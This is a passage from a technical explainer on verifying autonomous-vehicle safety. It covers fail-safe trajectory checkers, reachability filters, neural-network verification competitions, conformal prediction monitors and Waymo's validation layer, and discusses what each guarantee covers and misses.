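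Here C(t) is the set of states that are free of collisions at time t, whatever the others lawfully do. Computing S(t) exactly in traffic is too slow, but two parts of it have simple formulas. The first contains the states in which the ego vehicle is far enough behind the car ahead to brake:

distance to brake = v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + vδ

The ego vehicle has speed v, maximum braking a and reaction time δ, and the car ahead has speed v_b and maximum braking a_b. The formula holds if the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle. The second part contains the states in which the ego vehicle is far enough back to swerve into the next lane:

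distance to swerve = v × (√(2w/a_lat) + δ) − s_b

The lane change covers a sideways distance w at a sideways acceleration a_lat, and s_b is the distance the braking car ahead travels in the meantime. In their tests, Pek and Althoff used a = 4 m/s², a_lat = 8 m/s², w = 3.5 metres and δ = 0.3 seconds. With these values, an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs 15.5 metres to brake for a stationary car and 12.4 metres to swerve around it. At 15 m/s, it needs 32.6 metres to brake but only 18.5 metres to swerve. The checker can therefore intervene later if the next lane is free.

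Together, the two parts leave out some of the safe states in S(t). This error is acceptable because it only makes the car more cautious.

The time-to-react is the last moment at which the planned trajectory is still inside the set. In the example, the car can follow its plan for 44.5 metres, or 4.45 seconds, and still be able to brake.

**Attaching a fail-safe trajectory.** The checker plans an emergency path from that last safe point. For braking, it looks for the position s(t) along the road that solves, in simplified form,

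minimise the total of w_a × (acceleration)² + w_j × (jerk)² over the path, with s_min(t) ≤ s(t) ≤ s_max(t)

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and w_a and w_j are weights. The limits s_min and s_max come from the occupancy sets. The path must also end in the invariably safe set. The problem is convex, meaning it has no false minima where a solver can get stuck, so a standard solver can find the best path within milliseconds. If braking alone can't prevent a collision, the checker also plans a swerve and reduces the permitted braking, because braking and steering share the tyres' grip.

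**Testing for overlap.** The trajectory now consists of the safe part of the original plan followed by the emergency path. The checker computes the area O_ego(t) that the ego vehicle could occupy along it, including tracking errors, and compares it with the occupancy set O_b(t) of every other road user b:

O_ego(t) ∩ O_b(t) = ∅ for every b and every t up to the end of the trajectory

If the new trajectory passes the test, the car switches to it. If it fails, or the solver finds no emergency path, the car stays on the last trajectory that passed. That trajectory is still safe because its check covered everything other road users could lawfully do. In normal traffic, the car rarely reaches the emergency part of a trajectory, since a new trajectory replaces the old one first. Even after the car has started to brake, it can return to normal driving as soon as a new trajectory passes.

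Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the car always has a safe trajectory. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. If it has a safe trajectory in one planning cycle, then in the next it either gets a new one that has passed the safety check or keeps the old one.

The proof requires every trajectory to end in the invariably safe set. Without that condition, a five-second trajectory could pass the overlap test but end with the car doing 10 m/s just behind the lorry, and the car would crash in the sixth second. The condition ensures that the car has a way to stay safe after the trajectory ends, usually because it has stopped somewhere it is allowed to stop. Pek and colleagues also suggest storing the latest safe trajectory in a separate memory, so that the car can still carry it out if the checker's computer fails.

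### Tests with a bad planner

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they put a foam car in the lane and replaced the BMW's planner with a deliberately bad one that aimed for random speeds and wove from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the foam car. After seven seconds, it switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped just in front of the foam car.

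In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard while the BMW was driving at about 12.5 m/s, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. In a third, the sensors detected a foam pedestrian at the roadside, and the software simulated it walking into the lane at 1.5 m/s. Pek and Althoff timed this so that the BMW could not brake in time, and it swerved into the next lane. The checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds, and the BMW avoided a collision in all 127 experiments.

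The result is good evidence that a real car can carry out these emergency manoeuvres and that the simplified equations describe its motion well enough. It is much weaker evidence of how well the method handles real road users, because the others in the tests were dummies or simulations that behaved as the experimenters chose.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested the checker in more realistic traffic, using critical urban situations from recordings of real traffic. They paired it with a planner that was unaware of other road users, and the car still executed only safe trajectories. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, the group built its simulations from data it had collected on test drives in the city, and the software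 looks three to six seconds ahead.

### Overriding the planner only near the boundary

The Munich checker computes a new emergency path in every cycle, whereas a Hamilton-Jacobi safety filter does most of its computation before the car drives. The filter uses the value function V from the last section, which is positive wherever the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision, even under the worst allowed behaviour of other road users. On the road, the filter looks up V for the current state. If V is well above zero, the filter passes the planner's commands through unchanged. When V gets close to zero, it replaces them with the command that keeps V as high as possible.

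For a stationary lorry p metres ahead and maximum braking of 8 m/s², V is p − v²/16. At 15 m/s, the car needs 14.1 metres to stop. If the filter acts ten times a second, it can let the car hold its speed for another step if the gap is at least 15.6 metres, because the car travels 1.5 metres before the next decision. If the gap is smaller, the filter applies maximum braking.

This interferes with the planner as little as possible, but the passengers go from no braking to full braking at once. A gentler filter also limits how fast V may fall:

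choose the u closest to the planner's command such that dV/dt ≥ −γV for every allowed d

In the lorry example, dV/dt = −v − (v/8) × acceleration, so the acceleration may be at most 8(γV/v − 1). With γ = 2 per second, a car at 15 m/s has to start slowing when the gap is 21.6 metres. At 20 metres it has to brake at at least 1.7 m/s², and the required braking rises to the full 8 m/s² as V approaches zero. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply.

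*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes Hamilton-Jacobi filters as "task-preserving" because the car continues its journey after a correction, whereas a fail-safe manoeuvre ends the journey. The paper also refers readers to a 2024 survey of such filters by Hsu, Hu and Fisac.

This kind of filter can protect against another driver who is actively trying to cause a crash, if the engineers include that behaviour in the allowed disturbances. However, they must first compute V. As the last section showed, doing this on a grid is impractical for a busy street, and a neural network gives only an approximation. The Munich checker handles each road user separately, so ten times as many road users require roughly ten times as much computation for prediction.

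### Keeping two futures open

A filter or a fail-safe trajectory intervenes once something has gone wrong. Human drivers often prepare earlier, for example by easing off a little when a car in the next lane might cut in, so they can either carry on or brake. Planners can do the same by computing several trajectories that share their first part and separate later. Zheng and colleagues call this proactive, as opposed to reactive, safety.

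*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with reachable sets that the car learns as it drives. The software records the accelerations of each nearby vehicle and draws the smallest ellipse that contains them. It then computes the vehicle's reachable set, assuming the vehicle will never accelerate, brake or steer more sharply than the ellipse allows. If the vehicle exceeds those limits, the software enlarges the ellipse.

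The planner computes two trajectories with the same beginning. The main one must avoid the predicted positions of the other vehicles, and the backup must avoid every position in their reachable sets. The car can therefore drive efficiently as long as the backup is available. In simulation, the computation took 34 milliseconds on average. Yang and colleagues also tested the method on one-tenth-scale model vehicles.

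Learned limits make the sets much smaller. If another car has never exceeded 2 m/s² in either direction, its possible positions after two seconds span 8 metres, compared with 32 metres at a limit of 8 m/s². But a driver who has been gentle for ten minutes can still brake hard when a dog runs out, and the software learns this only after it happens. The proof for everyday driving therefore requires that no vehicle leave its ellipse for longer than the planning horizon, which was four seconds in the simulations. Engineers could start with an ellipse that covers the hardest possible braking, but because the ellipse never shrinks, most of the benefit would be lost.

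### Checking a language model's decisions

An onboard checker doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it can also be used with a large language model. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes the lanes, the car's motion and the surrounding traffic to the model in words. The model returns its three best actions, ranked. Each combines a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, left or right).

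The software translates each action into a logical formula. Accelerating in the current lane becomes

G(acceleration > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G(in current lane)

where G means "at every time step" and ∧ means "and". The checker computes all the states that the ego vehicle can reach while obeying the formula, and removes those in which it could collide. If nothing is left at some point before the end of the horizon, there is no safe way to carry out the action, and the checker tries the next one. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

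In one example, a car was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, and the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The reachable set for this was empty after 2.4 seconds, because the vehicle ahead was in the way. The second choice failed too, and the checker accepted the third, which was to slow down and stay in lane.

Lin and colleagues tested SANDRA in a simple motorway simulator, with 30 runs of about six seconds in each of three traffic settings. DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, finished between 53% and 93% of its runs without a collision, depending on the setting. SANDRA finished 73% to 83% when its checker used only each vehicle's most likely path and left out traffic rules. When the checker used sets of possible positions instead, SANDRA finished every run. The improvement seems to have come from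 the sets, since the language model was the same.

However, the acceptance test can only prove that an action is unsafe. The reachable set is an over-approximation, so even if it isn't empty, a safe trajectory may not exist. The safety guarantee comes from the accompanying fail-safe trajectory. The language model was also far too slow for traffic. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 83 metres. A small model running locally took 0.67 seconds.

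### What the guarantee covers

The Munich group guarantees what it calls legal safety, which means the ego vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. The guarantee leaves out many accidents. For example, no checker can stop someone from rear-ending a car stopped in a traffic jam. Pek and Althoff also ignore the vehicle behind when they plan a fail-safe trajectory in the same lane, because its driver is supposed to keep a safe distance. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for no good reason and the car behind hits it, the guarantee still holds, even if people are hurt.

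Pek and Althoff see an advantage in being able to prove after a collision that someone else broke the rules. This would help a manufacturer in court, but it is a weaker property than a low injury rate, which is probably what most people mean by a safe car.

The guarantee also doesn't cover anyone the car hasn't detected, like the child hidden behind the SUV in Santa Monica. Gruber and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user, and Pek and Althoff assume that they do so as soon as the road user comes into view. An onboard checker can make up for a bad planner and allow for an error in a pedestrian's measured position, but if the car doesn't detect the pedestrian at all, a trajectory that runs straight through that person passes every test.

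The assumed limits on how other road users move must also be right, and researchers have used different values. For the maximum acceleration or braking of other vehicles, Althoff and Dolan used 7 m/s², Pek and colleagues used 8, Lin and colleagues used 12, and Pek and Althoff used 5 in the BMW tests. After two seconds, a car's possible positions span 20 metres with a limit of 5 and 48 metres with a limit of 12. A modern car on a dry road can brake harder than 5 m/s², so a driver in front making an emergency stop could exceed the limit assumed in the BMW tests. Those tests also assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which is slower than a running child.

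Even the error bounds for the car's own sensors are statistical. Althoff and Dolan took some of theirs from the manufacturer's figures, using a range that contains 99.7% of readings if the errors are normally distributed. About one reading in 370 would then fall outside that range.

### Does checking make the car too cautious?

If a checker accounts for everything other road users might do, the car could brake for events that almost never happen, and it may be unable to merge, turn across traffic or pass a cyclist. Yang and colleagues add that switching suddenly to a backup trajectory can be uncomfortable for passengers.

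The Munich design avoids part of this problem because only the next short stretch and the emergency path have to be safe against everything, not the planner's whole long-term plan. A plan to overtake may fail the check as a whole, but its first second can still pass. By the end of that second, the checker has more information about what the other driver is doing.

Pek and Althoff also measured how often their checker would intervene. In March 2019, a human driver took a BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route in and around Munich in afternoon traffic. They later ran the checker on the recordings, treating the driver's steering and pedal inputs as the plan. They reported the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have triggered a fail-safe trajectory.

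| Reason for intervening | Checks | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| Very uncertain sensor picture | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | unjustified |
| Solver failed to find an existing path | 14 | unjustified |
| Vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | unjustified |

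Pek and Althoff counted 54 of the 101 interventions as unnecessary. Most of these should be fixable. For instance, the software didn't account for the rule that an oncoming driver turning across the road has to give way. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%, which they think passengers would not have noticed immediately.

Even a rate as low as 1.64% can mean frequent interventions, because it is a share of checks and the checker ran more than four times a second. The drives took 23 minutes on average, and the 54 unnecessary checks amount to about 12 seconds of driving. No intervention lasted longer than 1.75 seconds, so there must have been at least six or seven, or about one every three or four minutes. Passengers would probably find that annoying, and drivers behind might find it dangerous. The 18 interventions for a poor sensor picture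 may also have felt unnecessary to anyone in the car.

The study has other limits. It covers one route, on which the driver mostly had right of way. The test was also open-loop, meaning the checker never controlled the car. A planner designed to work with the checker might have triggered it less often than a human who follows other cars too closely.

SANDRA's tests ran in a closed loop, but only in simulation. With set-based prediction, the car took fail-safe actions in 4% to 8% of time steps. When the checker also enforced German traffic rules on safe distances, unnecessary braking and speed, the share rose to about 26%, and the car covered 16% to 25% less distance. Lin and colleagues attribute much of this to the simulator, which usually started the car too close to the vehicle in front, so it had to brake immediately to open a gap.

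The measured rates also depend on what the checker leaves out. Zheng and colleagues describe a way to include people the sensors can't see, by shrinking the set of safe states whenever something blocks the view. If a child could run out at 3 m/s from behind a parked car 1.5 metres from the ego vehicle's path, the child would reach the path in half a second. An ego vehicle with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 8 m/s² could stop by then only if it were driving at 1.6 m/s or less, about walking pace. No company could run a taxi service at that speed on every street with parked cars. Engineers therefore have to exclude some possible events from the proof, and each one they exclude makes the car less cautious and the guarantee narrower.

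## Can the neural network itself be proved safe?

The onboard checkers described in the last section accept or reject a planner's output without examining how the planner produced it. They still depend on perception to detect other road users, and perception is also a neural network. If engineers could prove properties of the networks themselves, the checkers would no longer have to rely on unproven perception, and there would be less need to override the planner.

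A network N turns an input x, such as an image or the car's speed and position, into an output N(x). To verify it, engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and try to prove that

N(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

If the network steers a car, engineers also have to bound where its outputs would take the car.

### Bounding the outputs

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function in this research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

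Interval propagation calculates a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron in a braking controller computes ReLU(v − 0.5p), where the speed v is between 14 and 16 m/s and the gap p is between 20 and 24 metres. The value of v − 0.5p is lowest at the lowest speed and largest gap (14 − 12 = 2) and highest at the highest speed and smallest gap (16 − 10 = 6). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output is between 2 and 6, and the next layer starts from that interval.

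This costs little more than running the network, but it treats the neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1

The value of y is always 0. Interval propagation uses only the range of each neuron, 0 to 1, so it bounds y between −1 and 1. In a real network, many neurons respond to the same inputs, and after a few layers the bounds can be too wide to prove anything.

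Linear methods instead describe each neuron by a formula in the network's inputs. Here x is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x and y = x − x = 0. Zonotopes also give the right answer, because both neurons share a generator, which cancels in the subtraction.

If x can also be negative, ReLU has a bend at zero and no single line fits it. The tool then encloses it between two lines. For x between −1 and 1,

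αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any slope α from 0 to 1

Using the upper line for one neuron and the lower line for the other gives y ≤ ½ + (½ − α)x. This bound reaches 1 when α is 0 or 1, which is no better than intervals, but it is ½ when α = ½. The choice of slope matters this much in large networks too, so current tools search for good slopes with the same kind of optimisation used to train networks.

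Even with the best slope, the bounds only show that y is between −½ and ½. Splitting the problem into two cases removes this error. If x is positive, both neurons output x, and if x is negative, both output 0, so y is 0 in either case. Branch and bound automates this process. It computes linear bounds and, where they are inconclusive, splits the inputs or a neuron into two cases and bounds each case again.

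If n neurons could fall on either side of zero, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. The problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, so probably no method is fast on every network. Good bounds let the tool discard most cases early.

### Proofs about aircraft, images and signs

Reluplex, a solver that Stanford researchers published in 2017, treated each ReLU as an either-or condition. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and split a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. The researchers tested it on ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, which allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that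 the original runs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems.

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2025, settling 2,575 instances with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It uses linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this approach.

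α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 instances on 553 networks. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The number of solved instances doesn't reliably indicate how often a proof would succeed on a new network, because the people who propose the instances choose difficult ones. For the vision transformers in the table below, they removed most images that a simple method could verify, as well as those for which a quick search found a counterexample.

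| Task | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable over ranges of five flight variables |
| Image labels, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to a 32 × 32 image |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small changes to every pixel |
| Image labels, VGG-16 | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

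Driving models built on large language models have billions of parameters. One with ten billion would be about 70 times the size of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. The two vision transformers in the table, which share their basic design with language models and many recent driving models, are much smaller than VGG-16. Their creators shrank them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they label only about 60% of images correctly.

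Verification tools also make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues counted five wrong or unsupported answers from the runner-up in 2025, even under the scoring rule more favourable to it. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes networks with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that claims to prove one of these networks safe must have a bug.

Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. A proof with a very thin margin may therefore not hold on the car's computer.

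### When the network controls the car

A network that gives acceptable commands at one moment can still cause a crash over several seconds, because each command changes its next input. Closed-loop analysis follows this cycle by alternating between the network and the car's motion:

1. Compute the range of network inputs for all states the car could be in.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give.
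3. Push the set of states forward by one control period under those commands, using set propagation.
4. Repeat from the new set.

Treating the commands as independent of the states soon makes the computed range of states too wide to be useful. For example, a controller might hold a car at 30 m/s by applying an acceleration of −5(v − 30). If the speed is between 30 and 30.2 m/s, the acceleration is between −1 and 0. Combining every speed with every acceleration gives speeds from 29.9 to 30.2 a tenth of a second later, a range half as wide again. After 50 rounds at that rate, the range would be about 600 million times as wide as at the start. But the controller brakes harder when the car is faster, so the true range shrinks to between 30 and 30.1 after the first round. Closed-loop tools therefore keep the linear relation between state and command.

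Sasaki and colleagues ran four such tools on 12 systems in ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools. One system is adaptive cruise control, in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which then slows down. The tools have to prove that for five seconds

gap ≥ 10 + 1.4v

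where the gap is in metres and v is the speed of the car behind. All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, although one of them assumed that the network reacts continuously instead of ten times a second.

The proof is valid but covers only a narrow case. The car in front is commanded to slow at 2 m/s², a quarter of the hardest braking that Pek and colleagues allow for. The network also receives exact distances and speeds, so the proof does not cover perception.

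CORA, the Munich toolbox, settled 21 of its 23 instances, proving 14 properties and showing that seven were false. One of the proofs covered only a smaller set of starting states than the test specified. These results have barely changed since 2025. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, and even at this size the tools have difficulty when the control period is short. In one test, balancing a pole on a cart, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps.

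The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. In one navigation test, a controller has to steer a simulated robot around an obstacle to a goal. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. For small controllers, changing the training method may help more than using a faster verification tool.

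### No formula for a pedestrian

The cruise-control requirement is easy to write down because it concerns a distance and a speed. A camera network receives an array of pixels and should report a pedestrian whenever the image contains one. Nobody has a formula for determining which arrays contain a pedestrian, and if engineers had one, they could use it instead of the network.

Researchers therefore verify a property that they can write down. They take an image x₀ and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image x that is almost identical:

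label(x) = label(x₀) whenever |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. The property is worth checking because changes that people hardly notice can make a well-trained network mislabel an image. But if the pedestrian takes a step to the left, thousands of pixels change by far more than ε, and the proof no longer applies. If the network misses the pedestrian in x₀, a successful proof shows only that it misses the pedestrian in all neighbouring images too.

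One of the traffic-sign networks recognised 96% of German signs in tests, but only 82% of Chinese signs of the same types. Proofs about small changes to photographs of German signs would not have revealed this difference.

Another benchmark covers camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, which is closer to what happens on a road. However, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 15 m/s travels in less than a millionth of a second.

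The competition's nearest equivalent to lane keeping is a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers trained a second network, a generator, to produce the camera's view from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the other two account for variations in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller makes one network with those four inputs, so the property being checked can refer to position and heading instead of pixels. The tools then check that the steering command stays within a set margin of the value given by a simple linear formula. Engineers can use the formula and its margin in closed-loop analysis.

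A related benchmark applies the idea to cars. One network generates an image of at most 64 × 64 pixels showing a vehicle at a specified distance ahead, and the tools check that a second network estimates roughly the same distance from the image.

This is the most promising way around the missing formula, but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw. If the generator never draws glare on wet tarmac, the proof doesn't cover it, and proving that a generator can draw everything a camera might see raises the original problem again. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 overview, lists both scale and the limited range of properties among the open challenges. Faster computers and better algorithms will help with scale, but researchers will still need a formal definition of a pedestrian.

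### Measuring the errors instead

When a proof is out of reach, engineers can measure how wrong a network tends to be and allow for that. Conformal prediction does this for a network of any size, without examining its weights. To predict where another car will be in two seconds, for example, engineers would

1. collect n cases that the network has not seen in training, and record the distance between the predicted and actual position in each;
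2. sort these errors and find q, the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the share of misses they will accept;
3. draw a circle of radius q around each new prediction on the road.

With 99 cases and δ = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the errors. The circle therefore has at least a 95% probability of containing the car's true position.

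The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) states this condition in its theorem on predicted trajectories. The condition fails when driving conditions change. If engineers collect their cases in dry weather and the car then drives in snow, where other cars brake and slide differently, most of the new errors could exceed q. The circle would still be labeled 95%, and engineers could not detect the problem from the old data.

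The probability also applies to one prediction at a time. Six circles along a trajectory, each with a 95% guarantee, may all be right only 70% of the time. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) deals with this by giving each trajectory a single score, its largest error relative to the usual error, so one calibration covers every time step.

Even in unchanged conditions, 95% is an average across all cases. If one case in 50 involves a pedestrian at night, the circles could miss all of those pedestrians and still be right 98% of the time. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) address this in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* by calibrating separately for different groups of cases. Their network predicts how far a car will stray from its planned path when its steering, brakes or motors are faulty.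 They built it from 33,300 simulated manoeuvres on measured roads in Braunschweig, Germany. Grouping solves the problem only for groups that engineers thought of in advance and have enough data for.

### A calibrated monitor on recorded traffic

*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a car's planned path, which researchers at NVIDIA, Stanford and the University of Southern California built using conformal prediction. The monitor rejects a plan if it crosses a region that another vehicle may occupy. The paper calls these regions forward reachable sets, but they contain only the vehicle's likely positions, not every possible one.

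The monitor starts with a neural network that predicts several possible futures for the other vehicle, such as turning or going straight on. For each future i, the network gives a probability pᵢ and a bell curve of possible positions. The monitor draws an ellipse around the centre of each curve and chooses the sizes cᵢ that

minimise the total area of the ellipses, with p₁(1 − e^(−c₁/2)) + p₂(1 − e^(−c₂/2)) + … ≥ τ

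Each bracket is the share of a bell curve inside its ellipse, and τ is the total probability the ellipses should contain. The problem is convex, so the monitor can solve it very quickly.

The network is overconfident, so the researchers calibrate the ellipses with 35,220 recorded examples. Each example's score is the factor by which the bell curves' variances must grow for the ellipses to include the vehicle's actual position. For the last of six predicted steps, the calibrated factor was about 32, which makes each ellipse 5.6 times as long and wide.

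The researchers tested the monitor on nuScenes, a public set of about 15 hours of driving in Singapore and Boston. The prediction network had trained only on the Singapore data. Since the recordings contain no collisions, they created some by altering the recording car's path in certain scenes. They aimed to cover 95% of actual positions.

| Region | City | Positions covered | Safe plans rejected | Collisions missed |
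|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own 99% region | Singapore | 55% | 1% | 33% |
| | Boston | 63% | 1% | 52% |
| Calibrated region | Singapore | 90% | 9% | 3% |
| | Boston | 90% | 5% | 13% |
| Calibrated, with fallback | Singapore | 95% | 13% | 0% |
| | Boston | 95% | 10% | 4% |
| Worst-case reachable set | Singapore | 99.5% | 44% | 0% |
| | Boston | 99.5% | 45% | 0% |

Calibration helped. The network's own "99%" region covered only 55% of positions in Singapore, and the worst-case set would have rejected nearly half of all safe plans. But even in Singapore, the calibrated region fell five percentage points short of its target. One possible reason is that successive moments of the same drive resemble each other, so the 35,220 examples contain less information than the same number of independent ones would.

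The monitor missed 3% of collisions in Singapore and 13% in Boston, although the region covered the same share of positions in both cities. The reported percentages are consistent with one miss in 33 collisions in Singapore and seven in 54 in Boston. With numbers that small, the increase could be chance. If the increase is real, average coverage can hold steady while the monitor misses a larger share of collisions.

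The fallback in the table responds to changed conditions. The monitor continually compares other vehicles' movements with the predictions. When its confidence in the network drops below a threshold, it switches to a more cautious reachable set, based on the network's range of plausible steering and acceleration. The fallback caught more collisions in both cities but rejected more safe plans. It also took 0.21 seconds per check instead of 0.02, which is slow for an emergency.

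*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction, which enlarges the prediction region after a miss and shrinks it after a run of successes. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target rate even if conditions change. However, the monitor enlarges the region only after a miss, and on the road a miss could lead to a collision.

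A 95% guarantee is also far from what a car needs. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, puts the requirement at about one failure in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. The two figures are not directly comparable, because in most misses the vehicle leaves its predicted region without hitting anyone. But a stricter guarantee needs more data. According to *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, a warning system that is allowed to miss a share ε of dangerous situations needs about 1/ε examples for calibration. If a dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 hours and every miss leads to a crash, the system can miss only one in 10,000 to reach 10 million hours between failures. Collecting 10,000 such situations on the road would take about 10 million hours.

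## What safety checks do companies build into their cars?

Nobody can yet prove a large driving network safe, so several companies pair the network with a simpler onboard checker. If the checker rejects one of the network's trajectories, the car uses another proposal or a fallback, such as a fail-safe trajectory.

Engineers then have to verify the checker and the fallback instead of the planner. This is less work because the checker only has to recognise dangerous paths, not find good ones. *A Formal Safety Net* (2019) describes a checker that keeps ground robots safe even when the controller it supervises is untrusted, with proofs that extend down to the machine code. The guarantee holds only if the waypoints are safe and the robot moves as modelled.

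The design is weakest where the planner and the checker share information. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses one such path in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours. But suppose perception misses a pedestrian in the car's path once in 100,000 hours, and both components use the same list of objects. The planner then proposes a path toward the pedestrian and the checker approves it. These cases would make up 99% of all failures, and a better checker would hardly reduce the total.

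A checker with its own perception can catch some of these errors, provided that the two perception systems make different mistakes.

### Waymo's driving model

Waymo described its current software in a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, linked the post's timing to recent incidents in which pets died, though a Waymo spokesperson denied that it was a response to bad press. The software centres on the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three main parts.

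**The sensor fusion encoder** combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects with their attributes. It also produces embeddings, long lists of numbers that carry further information between parts of the network but can't be read directly by people.

**The driving vision-language model** uses general knowledge to interpret camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's AI model, then fine-tuned it on driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear. The encoder alone might treat that lane as drivable, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to take another route or turn around.

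**The world decoder** uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do, produce a detailed map and generate trajectories for the car. It also produces what Waymo calls "signals for trajectory validation".

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo explained that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness, so an encoder handles immediate reactions.

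Waymo's full-size models are too big to run in a car, so the company uses them as teachers to train smaller student models that reproduce their behaviour, a process known as distillation. The onboard software has the same structure as the large model, but test results for the teacher don't automatically apply to the student. Engineers have to test the student itself, because it can match its teacher closely on average and still differ in a rare situation.

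### Waymo's validation layer

A separate onboard layer checks the trajectories that the student model generates. In the 2025 post, Waymo called this layer "rigorous" but did not explain how it works. In the August 2026 post, Waymo said the layer is independent and "AI-based", and that it checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". If a path would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

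If "AI-based" means that Waymo's layer relies on neural networks, the layer is much harder to verify than the short, conventional code of the Munich checker. Perhaps the learned part only estimates what other drivers will do, and ordinary code then applies the limits. Waymo hasn't explained how it divides the work between the two.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the planner. The decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and Waymo says the model's list of objects makes validation in the car possible. The layer therefore probably uses at least some of the planner's perception. If it has no other source, the planner and the layer could both miss a pedestrian whom the encoder fails to detect.

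Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses with flashing red lights, which a check against traffic laws should have prevented. The checking layer may have lacked the rule, or the perception system may have misread the bus. Waymo's descriptions of the layer are too general to tell which.

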